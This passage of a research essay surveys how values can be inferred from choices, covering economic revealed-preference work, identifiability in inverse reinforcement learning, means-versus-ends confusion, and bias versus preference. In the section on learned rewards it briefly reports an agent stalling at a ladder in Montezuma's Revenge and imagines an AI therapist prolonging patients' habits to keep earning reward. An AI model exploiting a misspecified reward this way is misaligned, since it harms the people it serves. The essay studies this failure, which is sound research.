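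The observer could get the €4 figure by reading out many different numbers and recording the bids. If the bids for milk chocolate ran from €36 to €44, that would show how far the numbers can move them, but the observer would still have to assume that the chocolate's true worth to the person lies inside that range. This normative assumption is fairly mild, but it can fail. Suppose the auctioneer also describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour", and that these words add €10 to the bid for milk and take €10 off the bid for dark. Someone who values milk chocolate at €30 and dark at €40 would then bid €40 for milk and €30 for dark. An observer who had considered only the effect of the numbers would be certain that this person prefers milk by at least €2, when in fact they prefer dark by €10.

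### Learning from people's mistakes

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that economists could never infer what people want from choices alone, even if people were perfectly rational. Some economists have feared that allowing for mistakes would create this problem. Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme example is a person who always takes cake over a painful death, but who would be happiest if death were the only option. Her well-being depends on which options she has as well as on which one she takes. No choice could reveal this, because whenever she has a choice, death is not the only option. More plausibly, someone who shares whenever they can may enjoy sharing, or may share only to avoid guilt and be happier if the opportunity never arose.

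Common sense rules out the wish for unavoidable death, but relying on it is also an assumption. In the terms used here, an observer has to restrict the reward functions as well as the planners. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that since economists make such assumptions anyway, they may as well choose ones that let them learn about mistakes and preferences together.

They illustrate this with a person who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, the bettor prefers a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. After three tails, the bettor makes the mirror-image choice, and after seeing no flips, takes whichever bet pays more overall. If money is worth the same to the bettor however the coin lands, choosing the worse-paying bet makes sense only if the bettor thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. This mistake is the *gambler's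 fallacy*, the belief that a result is due because it hasn't come up for a while.

Next, the person chooses between two bets with fruit as prizes. After three heads, they prefer a bet that gives 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to one that gives 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. Taken alone, this choice has two natural explanations: they like oranges more and expect tails, or they like apples more and expect heads. The money bets rule out the second, so the person likes oranges more, even though they have never chosen between an orange and an apple. This holds whether they think tails is slightly or much more likely, so the observer needs to know only the direction of their mistake.

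An observer who assumed the person makes no mistakes would have to suppose that the person enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. That would also explain the money bets, but the same enjoyment could then explain the choice of fruit, so the observer would learn nothing from that choice about the person's liking for oranges. Here, recognising a mistake lets the observer learn more about what the person wants.

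*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), a longer chapter by Kőszegi and Rabin, discusses the method's limits. The method relies on money having the same value whatever happens. That is reasonable for coin flips, but not for an investor who bets on the stock market when their savings are already in it, since they would need the money more if the market fell.

The problem is harder when the observer can see that someone made a mistake but not which one. The chapter describes a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but who asks for anaesthetic during labour. Her later choice serves her better if she was unable to imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice does if she wants to give birth without anaesthetic and lacks the self-control to go through with it. If both planners are admissible, the observer can learn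 that she mispredicted her own choice, but not which kind of birth is better for her. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour on which the two explanations differ, as economists do with any pair of competing theories.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the dispute over which choices are mistakes by defining what is better for a person in terms of what the person chooses, without inferring hidden preferences. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They write this as x P* y and say that the person *unambiguously chooses* x over y.

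The definition has to hold across different circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel describe each situation by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect the choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. One example is the number the auctioneer reads out. If it can move a person's bids for milk chocolate anywhere from €36 to €44, the person always takes the chocolate over €35 and always takes €45 over the chocolate. At €40 their choice depends on the number, so the definition ranks neither option above the other. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the rest unranked.

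This ordering never goes round in a circle, however erratic the person is. Suppose they unambiguously chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Offered all three, they could not choose b, because a is available, and c and a would be ruled out in the same way by b and c. But they would choose something, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes rank an option the person chose below another they could have had.

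The rule can accept more than one option. In an example loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking nothing is best for the shopper, because they chose that from the full display, or that the strawberry jam is best, because they chose it whenever the decision was simple, and the rule accepts both answers.

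Bernheim and Rangel don't need a theory of how people think, but they must decide which situations count. The more situations they include, the more often choices conflict and the fewer pairs their rule can rank. They accept that an observer may have reasons to discard some choices, but ask the observer to state those reasons. If a person chooses y over x a day ahead but x over y when the day comes, the observer cannot tell from the choices alone which one to discard.

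The rule also treats a mistake as a preference if the person makes it in every situation that counts. A lottery buyer who always misjudges the odds unambiguously chooses the ticket over the two dollars. The observer could discard purchases by people who misjudge the odds, but identifying those people requires an assumption like Kőszegi and Rabin's about the value of money. Bernheim and Rangel's approach therefore works best for biases that vary with circumstances, like the effect of the auctioneer's numbers.

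### People who ignore the default

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what the same person would choose in different circumstances, but an observer usually sees each person choose only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much an observer can still learn about the preferences of a whole population.

They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40 percent allow it, and if they have to opt out, 65 percent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

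- What a customer wants doesn't depend on which option is the default.
- The customers who face each default are comparable, as they would be if the company assigned them at random.
- Customers who would choose the same option under either default prefer that option.
- The default never drives anyone away from itself, so nobody shares their data only when they have to opt in.

Under these assumptions, anyone who acts against the default reveals a preference. The 40 percent who opt in want to share their data, and the 35 percent who opt out do not. Because the two groups are comparable, both percentages apply to the whole population, so 75 percent of people ignore the default and 25 percent follow it. Among those who ignore it, 40/75, or about 53 percent, want to share.

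The preferences of the other 25 percent are unknown. If none of them want to share their data, 40 percent of all customers do, and if all of them want to, 65 percent do. The majority's preference therefore cannot be learned. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 5 and 100 percent.

New evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the company simplifies its privacy page, and now 45 percent of customers opt in when sharing is off by default and 50 percent leave it on when it is on by default. Only 5 percent still follow the default, so the observer can conclude that between 45 and 50 percent want to share, which is not a majority. The observer must also assume that the simpler page changes how many customers follow the default without changing what anyone wants.

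Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 it began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under the old system and 85.9 percent under the new one. The share of employees who really prefer to be in the plan depends on what one assumes:

| Assumptions | Share who prefer to enrol |
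|---|---|
| The first three above | 35.0 to 100% |
| All four | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| All four, and people who ignore the default are at least as likely to want the plan as those who follow it | 49.1 to 77.7% |
| All four, and both groups are equally likely to want it | 77.7% |
| All four, and both groups are equally likely to want it among employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| All four, and people follow the default when too little is at stake to bother choosing | 69.2% |

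With all four assumptions, an observer narrowly fails to learn whether most employees want the plan, because 49.1 percent is just under half. Each of the last three rows adds enough assumptions to give a single figure. These figures differ, but all are well above half. So an observer who accepts that one of these three accounts is right, without knowing which, can conclude that most employees want the plan.

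Behaviour can count against some of these assumptions. If automatic enrolment had reduced participation in any group of employees, that would have refuted the assumption that the default never drives people away. Goldin and Reck compared employees by pay, age, sex and race, and participation rose in every group. They also found that in groups where more people ignore the default, more people tend to want the plan, which makes the 77.7 percent figure doubtful.

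The assumption that consistent choosers get what they want is harder to check. An employee might stay out of the plan under either default because they give too much weight to money today, and the method would count them as preferring not to save. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach corrects only for mistakes that vary with the default and, like traditional revealed preference, treats every other mistake as a preference. Observing choices about both immediate and later payments would help reveal impatience, but the observer would then have to decide which of those choices reflect what the person wants.

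### Sets of reward functions

Computer scientists have taken up the same approach. Skalse and colleagues follow the econometrician Charles Manski, who described every answer that remains possible under given assumptions. Researchers in reward learning had more often added assumptions until only one answer was left.

They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into what the observer sees. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f turns both into the same data. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer can learn only which group R* belongs to, even with unlimited data. Their test of whether data are sufficient for a task also applies to questions about the person's values. The learnable claims defined above are the case where the question has a yes-or-no answer and only one planner is admissible. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement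 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this analysis to agents who do not discount the future at a constant rate.

Skalse and colleagues show that a claim can be learnable in one environment and not in another. Suppose someone regularly takes a ferry that meets calm seas on half its crossings and rough seas on the other half, and never knows which to expect. Their decision to board depends only on the average reward of a crossing. A reward of 10 for calm seas and 0 for rough fits their behaviour as well as 5 for each, or 0 for calm and 10 for rough. An observer may be able to learn that they like the ferry as it is. But if the ferry moves to a sheltered route where the sea is always calm, a crossing could be worth 10, 5 or 0 to them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do for this passenger, the reward the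 observer infers for every action whose consequences change could be anything in the new environment.

All of this assumes that the planner is known. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume much less. They consider several people who pursue the same goals with different degrees of skill, and set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits. They assume nothing else about how these people think. One person when rested, tired or in a hurry could count as several demonstrators, as long as their values stay the same.

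Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator's limit is tight enough relative to the time they spend on situations and actions that nobody has tried before. They also show that the observer can closely recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy, provided that the demonstrators together try enough of the possible situations and actions. On some of the same data, a standard method based on noisy rationality and another based on ranking the demonstrators keep returning reward functions that are wrong by a fixed margin.

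The limits work here as the €4 limit did for the chocolate, and they carry the same risk. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits are loose enough to keep the true reward function in the set. If the observer overestimates someone's skill, the true reward function may be ruled out, and adding more people can't bring it back.

Limiting how badly people do also can never rule out total indifference, and neither can watching a perfect chooser, so a flat reward function is always in the feasible set. Such limits alone therefore cannot show that somebody strictly prefers one thing to another, and Kim and colleagues add further requirements to exclude flat rewards. The chocolate bids avoid this problem because the person bids in euros and the observer assumes that euros matter to them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) provides a similar scale by adding known rewards for particular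 tasks to the person's unknown ones. If two candidates for the unknown rewards make the same behaviour best in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant. An observer who could set enough tasks would therefore learn how strongly the person wants things, as well as the order in which they rank them.

The same reasoning applies when the observer knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an AI system in circumstances where nobody has watched it. They assume that the system chooses what it expects to work best and has learned the true effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer doesn't know how the system expects the world to work elsewhere.

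In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and at that level A works for all of them and B for half. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that level. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond, because they have never been at that level. If the system predicts that A would fail for all of them and B would work, its predicted success rates are 40 percent for A and 80 percent for B. If it predicts the opposite, the rates are 100 and 20 percent. The system's estimate of A's advantage over B therefore lies between −40 and 80 percentage points. As with the bids of €32 and €30, the range includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

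If 90 percent of patients had already been at that level, with the same success rates, the range would have been 35 to 55 points, and the observer could have predicted that the system would choose A. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of this behaviour can establish whether the system's decisions are fair or harmful according to its own model of the world.

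## What makes one value easier to learn than another

A value is easier to learn if its effect on a person's choices is large compared with their likely errors. In the chocolate auction, the gap between the bids had to be more than twice the largest possible error. A woman's dislike of burns would pass a similar test under almost any limit on her errors, because few biases could lead her to choose a burn. Her preference between two similar teas would pass only if we assumed her errors were very small, since even a slight bias could decide which one she buys.

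Small differences in value are harder to detect than large ones, even if all of a person's errors are random. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), noisy rationality captures an important fact about people, that they make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If the options differ by Δ, the model predicts that a person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where a higher β means fewer random errors. When βΔ is 3, this is 95 percent, so one choice is good evidence of what she prefers. When βΔ is 0.1, it is 52.5 percent, and the observer needs about 1,100 choices before the majority has a 95 percent chance of favouring the better option. Observing more choices doesn't correct systematic errors. If a shop always keeps the worse of two teas at eye level, a thousand purchases may all reflect the same bias.

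A value is also easier to learn if it affects many kinds of situation. The woman wears oven gloves, tests the bathwater, lets her soup cool and keeps away from bonfires. An observer who thinks she likes burns has to explain each of these habits as a mistake. Suppose each choice has a one in five chance of having been reversed by a bias. If the biases are independent, the chance that all four are reversed is 1 in 625. But the biases may share a cause, such as a false belief that affects everything she does near heat, in which case four situations provide little more evidence than one.

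The same applies when the observer sets limits on errors. The chocolate bids of €32 and €30 put the gap in value between −€6 and €10. Suppose the person also trades chocolate bars with a friend, where nobody reads out numbers, and the trades put the gap between €1 and €14. If the person's tastes are the same in both settings, the gap must be between €1 and €10, so they prefer milk chocolate. The bids and the observer's limit on errors in the auction are the same as before.

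Some values never affect a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Someone who puts spiders out every autumn shows how they feel about spiders, but most people never encounter a scorpion, so their behaviour doesn't show how they feel about one. A real observer has only a record of the situations that arose, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

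### Why ends are harder to learn than means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, vegetables are an *instrumental goal*, a means to something else, and health is closer to a *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake. The assistant should cook more vegetables if it accepts the first explanation, but look for a healthier ice cream if it accepts the second.

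To learn that Alice would rather have the vegetables, the assistant only has to assume that she picks what she thinks is better overall. Learning why is harder, because the assistant has to separate how much she enjoys the meal from what she expects to follow from it, which requires knowing what she believes about food and health. A choice between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream would show whether she chose the vegetables for their health benefits, but she may never face that choice. Ends are harder to learn than means partly because everyday choices seldom separate the two. An observer who sees a chess player take the opponent's queen in game after game learns that the player wants something else more only when the player passes up a queen to deliver checkmate.

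A common method of learning rewards doesn't account for this distinction. People see pairs of short sequences of events and say which they prefer, and the method assumes that their answers depend only on the rewards within each sequence. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone watching a robot hunt for treasure will usually prefer the sequence that brings the robot closer, even if it doesn't reach the treasure in either one.

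A situation's *prospects* are the total reward that a person expects to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues prove that the common method learns the wrong reward if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them partly by the prospects of the situations they lead to. The method treats the whole difference between two of these situations as a difference in immediate reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the situations, the learned reward for each situation equals its prospects plus a constant.

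This can do harm even though a machine that seeks out promising situations seems to be heading the right way. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three situations, to which we add numbers. A machine spends most of its time in a common situation worth 0 points. When it tries to leave, it succeeds on average once in 100 steps and reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, worth 100 points, after which it returns to the common situation. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

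Suppose the learned reward function gives 5 points to the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct. Staying at the instrumental goal then appears to earn 5 points per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only about 1, so the machine stays there forever. It loses a point at every step under the person's real reward function, which is the worst average any policy could produce.

The general result concerns a learned reward function that mixes the true rewards R with the prospects V:

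R̂ = (1 − w) · R + w · V,

where w is the degree of confusion between means and ends. (Changing the units of R̂ or adding a constant makes no difference.) For any fixed w above zero, however small, the machine adopts the worst policy if the terminal goal is valuable enough and the wait in the common situation is long enough. With the numbers above, a w of just over 2 percent is enough.

The trouble arises when the machine can't return often to the most rewarding situation but can linger in another that has good prospects and a poor reward. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a reward function learned from people, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients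 with compulsive habits. It keeps getting them to resist for a minute at a time, because it earns reward for each small success and none after a cure. Their theorem covers only the three-situation example, and they expect confusion in real systems to be messier than a weighted average. The game shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how often it does.

Rewarding progress towards a goal doesn't have to cause this. Suppose the machine's reward is the increase in prospects when it moves to a better situation, and it loses the same amount when it moves back. This is the reward shaping described earlier, with Φ equal to the prospects, so the best policy stays the same and the machine gains nothing extra by standing still at the top of the ladder. Knox and colleagues studied a reward function of this kind in 2024 and found that agents still did badly when the learned version was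 only approximately right.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning the rewards and the prospects separately. They assume that a person scores a sequence of situations s₀ to s_T and actions a₀ to a_(T−1) by

R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T),

the rewards along the way plus the prospects at the end. If two sequences end in the same situation, the prospects cancel, so any preference between them must come from the rewards. Alice could choose between two weeks of meals that leave her equally healthy, and if she picked the week with the ice cream, the assistant would learn that she likes it.

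The person's expectations can be wrong. In one example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers that it go left, because they wrongly believe the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge. An observer who knew the real layout and assumed the person did too would conclude that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method can instead attribute the choice to the person's high expectations of what lies beyond that edge.

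They prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person compares short sequences by imagining how each would continue. The person must use one consistent picture of the world and of future behaviour, and in that picture the starting point must not affect the long-run average. If both assumptions hold, any combination of rewards and prospects that fits all of the person's comparisons has rewards that rank complete futures correctly.

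So an observer can learn a person's ends even if the person has false beliefs, but the observer must still make assumptions about how the person chooses. Someone who judges a holiday by its best day, for example, doesn't add up its rewards in the way the formula requires. The observer could then mistake a quirk of judgement for something the person wants.

### Inferring values from other values

People value many outcomes that they never get to influence, so asking them to compare more sequences would still leave out most of what they care about. An observer has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample, which de Font-Reaulx calls the *value generalization problem*. The problem is harder for more powerful machines. A machine that picks the next song needs to predict only a person's taste in music, and can often do so from what similar listeners enjoy, but there would be no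 such record for a machine that could change the world in unprecedented ways.

People nevertheless predict each other's values all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin almost certainly wants, like health. The proposed solution is to give machines the same ability. If outcome o matters partly because it makes another outcome x more or less likely, then what o is worth to someone is

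W(o) = r(o) + [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] · [W(x) − W(not x)].

r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and the probabilities are those the person believes. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 100 points to Miriam and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 percent. The vaccine's protection is worth 15 points to her. If the discomfort of the injection takes away 5 points, vaccination is worth 10 overall, and an observer can predict that she wants it before she has had the chance to get it.

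An observer can also reason backwards, from Miriam wanting the vaccine to her wanting to avoid flu, but less precisely. If the vaccine's protection is worth 15 points to her, she might value avoiding flu at 100 points and believe the vaccine cuts her risk by 15 percentage points, or value it at 300 points and believe the vaccine cuts her risk by 5 percentage points. An observer who doesn't know her beliefs can't tell which, so the difficulty with learning ends arises here too.

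Observers who infer values from actions already assume that people act on their values. To infer values from other values, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, they must also assume that people want whatever they believe will serve their ends. An observer might wrongly infer that Miriam wants the flu vaccine because she hates flu and trusts the vaccine. She may never have connected the two, or she may want to avoid needles for reasons the observer has left out. De Font-Reaulx cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that brains calculate expected value. This supports the idea that values depend on each other, but it doesn't show that people work out the connections correctly.

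The formula also doesn't help rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair. If r and W both change sign for every outcome, the formula still holds, so the links between Miriam's values look the same in both accounts.

The method is most convincing when an outcome affects many ends in the same direction. A scorpion threatens health, sleep and peace of mind, so the prediction holds even if the observer is badly wrong about how much each of these matters. De Font-Reaulx reasonably expects the same of unprecedented catastrophes. But a pill that would end a widow's grief would spare her pain and might also take away something she feels she owes her husband. To predict whether she would want it, the observer would need to know how strongly she holds each value, and a small error could reverse the prediction.

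People may also value something because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because they think it is harmless, and who would stop if they knew otherwise. An observer who knows this can predict both that the person wants cigarettes now and that they would not want them if they knew the facts. Inferring both preferences doesn't settle which one a machine should act on.

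### How difficulty grows with the number of values

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) consider someone who weighs many things at once. A driver, for instance, cares about avoiding collisions, keeping a reasonable speed and staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng call these *features* and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k of them. Their algorithm estimates how much of each feature the driving produces over time, then finds a policy that produces nearly the same totals. Because the reward depends only on the features, this policy does almost as well as the driver's, whatever the weights are.

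They prove that it is enough to watch m separate demonstrations, where

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ).

Here ε is how far the machine's total reward may fall below the driver's, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000.

The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) uses this calculation to argue that human values are learnable only because they are simpler than they look. Its author suggests that evolution could steer behaviour only through a few narrow channels in the brain, and that people's many apparent values therefore come from perhaps 10 underlying dimensions. If there were 1,000, learning them would take over 20 billion demonstrations, which the author considers hopeless. The author is confident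 in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations is enough, but they don't establish whether far fewer would also be enough. The essay also calls an ε of 0.1 a 10 percent tolerance. But in the theorem, the reward at each step can be as high as 1, so with γ at 0.99 the total can reach 100, and 0.1 is only 0.1 percent of that. Allowing an error of 10 points, which is 10 percent of the maximum, divides the number of demonstrations by 10,000.

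A later result removes most of the growth with k as well. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove that

m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

is enough for a different algorithm, where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The factor of k outside the logarithm has gone. Abbeel and Ng require the combined error across all the feature totals to be small, and more features mean more errors to combine. But the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can never be larger than the largest error in a single total. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too.

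| Bound and permitted error | 10 features | 1,000 features | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.1 points | 120 million | 21 billion | 177-fold |
| Original, 10 points | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177-fold |
| Later, 0.1 points | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8-fold |

(The last row assumes that the algorithm makes no other approximation errors.)

These bounds also guarantee only that a machine will do about as well as the person it watches, which is easier than learning the person's values. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the person's reward function. Both results take the list of features as given, although finding out what people care about may be the hardest part. Even with few dimensions, it remains ambiguous whether a person's behaviour reflects their values or their mistakes.

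Whether human values have few dimensions is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. As evidence that they do, the essay cites language models, in which a few directions of internal activity seem to track whether something is good or bad. A commenter replied that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. The commenter also argued that simple reward circuits in the brain can still produce complicated values, because people also learn from a complicated world.

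Other evidence comes from models that represent each person's reward function as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* explains that once the shared functions are in place, a model needs very few comparisons to fit a new person because it only has to learn a handful of weights. However, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that one such method predicted 99.5 percent of the choices in its training data but only 61 percent of new ones, compared with 64 percent for a base model. A version designed to avoid memorising the data reached 67 percent, but adapting it to unfamiliar people didn't make it more accurate.

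Even a successful model of this kind would show only that people differ in a few ways. What they have in common could still be very complicated, and the model would store it in the shared functions. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) attributes its success with small amounts of data to a compact set of criteria behind people's preferences. But a short criterion such as "be accurate" is useful only to a reader or language model that already knows what accuracy involves.

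The essay proposes a better test, which measures how quickly predictions improve as a person answers more questions about their values. With about 10 dimensions, the improvement should level off after roughly 150 comparisons. That would show that a few dimensions are enough to predict answers to such questions, though choices the questions never covered could still depend on other dimensions.

### Agreeing on all human values

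Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, asks how the number of values affects how much people and machines would have to tell each other to reach agreement. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with high probability, every two agents end up within ε of each other in what they expect each objective to be worth. Nayebi assumes the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so that any difficulty comes from communication alone.

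In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. To prove this, Nayebi gives each agent a private number for each objective and makes the objective depend on the sum. Two agents can't agree on the sum to within ε unless they exchange about log(1/ε) bits about their numbers, and there are roughly N²/2 pairs. The numbers for one objective reveal nothing about the numbers for another, so the agents have to start again for each of the M objectives.

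This bound is small for a modest number of values. For one person and one machine to agree to within a thousandth, each objective takes about 10 bits, ignoring constant factors. A thousand objectives take about 10,000 bits, less than a page of text. The bound becomes impractically large if people have a separate objective for every possible state of the world, because just 50 yes-or-no features give about a quadrillion states.

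In the 2026 version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. Nayebi's theorem shows that some collections of objectives are intractable, but human values may not be one of them. The worst case depends on objectives so unrelated that learning one gives no information about the others. If de Font-Reaulx is right that most values follow from more basic ones, learning a few would reveal much about the rest. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against specifying unrelated values one by one, but a weaker one against learning values that have a common source.

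Nayebi's results on rare events are harder to avoid by finding such a source. Nayebi constructs cases in which agents with limited computing power learn about each other by sampling. Their initial beliefs differ by a small amount ν, and they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to exchange messages. If they disagree about something that happens once in a million cases, they need about a million samples. A rare event doesn't appear any sooner when the stakes are high, so Nayebi recommends searching deliberately for dangerous situations instead of sampling all situations evenly.

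## Telling values apart from heuristics and biases

An observer can often discover that someone follows a rule without learning why. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket whenever the jackpot passes 500 million dollars. After watching her for a year, the observer can predict which weeks she will buy one. She may mistakenly think that a large jackpot makes a ticket a good investment. She may use the threshold as a harmless heuristic to avoid deciding every week. Or she may enjoy playing when everyone at work is talking about the draw, in which case the rule serves something she values.

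Predicting a heuristic is easier than classifying it. Her purchases will soon reveal a mistake about the threshold, but they may never reveal a mistake about the reason, because all three explanations predict the same purchases.

### Three prices for chocolate

Armstrong's essay *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolate. In the first, the anchoring effect described earlier, the last digits of people's social security numbers influence the price they name. In the second, one vendor is polite and another is very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the polite vendor more. In the third, one batch of chocolate is delicious and the other is disgusting.

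An observer who records only prices sees the same pattern three times, but people judge the three cases differently. Almost everyone calls the effect of the digits a bias, and nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. Almost everyone calls the effect of taste a preference. People are likely to disagree about the vendor, because rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but a buyer may reasonably prefer to deal with someone pleasant. A reader of the essay suggested that the vendor's manners might instead affect the buyer's beliefs about the chocolate, since a rude vendor who is still in business must sell excellent chocolate.

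From the chocolate bids discussed earlier, an observer could learn which bar someone preferred without deciding whether anchoring was an error. A shopping assistant sometimes has to decide whether an influence on the buyer's choices is a bias or a value. Ordering from the rude vendor to save a euro helps the buyer only if they don't care about the vendor's manners. The size of the effect on what they will pay isn't enough to tell whether they care, because a strong bias can change that price more than a mild preference does.

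### Whether a few labels are enough

People could tell a machine which effects are biases, but they could never list them all. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) sets out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how much a short list would help.

In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "the effect of the digits is a bias", and add some general statements, such as "people are at least weakly rational". The machine uses these to form categories of preference, belief and bias that closely match the human ones. It can then draw on everything people have written about themselves, including psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

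Without the labels, all this writing is just more behaviour. A machine could predict when people write "I wish I hadn't bought that" without treating the sentence as a report of a mistake. One of the simplest explanations of all the texts is still that everyone is fully rational and writes whatever suits them. A few labels could teach the machine enough about what a preference is for it to start interpreting such sentences as people mean them. A small amount of labelling might therefore solve a problem that seems to need a great deal of information, because the information is already in the texts and the labels help the machine interpret it.

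In the pessimistic scenario, biases have too little in common for this to work. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, because in both cases a detail of the situation changes what someone will pay. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control are quite different from anchoring and from each other. Some biases therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases.

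Suppose an employer gives the same job application a lower mark when the name on it suggests that the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority. A machine trained only on examples of anchoring might have learned that numbers people have just heard shouldn't affect prices, a rule that doesn't apply to names. It might instead have learned that a detail shouldn't matter unless it affects the quality of the thing being judged. By that rule the employer is biased, but so is anyone who avoids a rude vendor or treasures a grandmother's ring above an identical one from a shop.

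Armstrong's later essay *What are biases, anyway?* sorts biases by the part of a decision they change. Limited thinking time affects how well people predict consequences, and random error affects which action they select. Weakness of will gives short-term wishes more weight than long-term ones. Prejudice has the same form as a preference, but people often don't endorse it and would rather not have it. The essay suggests that anchoring may have this form too, or may be a flaw in how people estimate quantities.

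This makes anchoring and racial prejudice look more alike than they did in the 2020 essay, but the machine's task is no easier, because they are alike in resembling preferences. An employer who would be ashamed of the lower marks and one who would defend them may mark every application identically. The machine can't tell from the marks alone whether they show a bias the employer would disown, because that depends partly on what the employer thinks of their own reaction.

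In the pessimistic scenario, more intelligence would not solve the machine's problem. Armstrong compares the machine to an image classifier that has too few labelled examples of ambiguous pictures and would make mistakes however intelligent it was. More reading might not help either. For example, one website quotes the Greek historian Herodotus as saying that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what wars Herodotus knew about and whether he was exaggerating. But asking these questions requires already understanding what preferences and beliefs are, and a machine without that understanding would learn only that somebody wrote the sentence.

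The machine's categories would then match the human ones near the labelled examples but not elsewhere. People could correct each error as they found it, but unfamiliar kinds of cases would produce new ones.

### The assumptions people share

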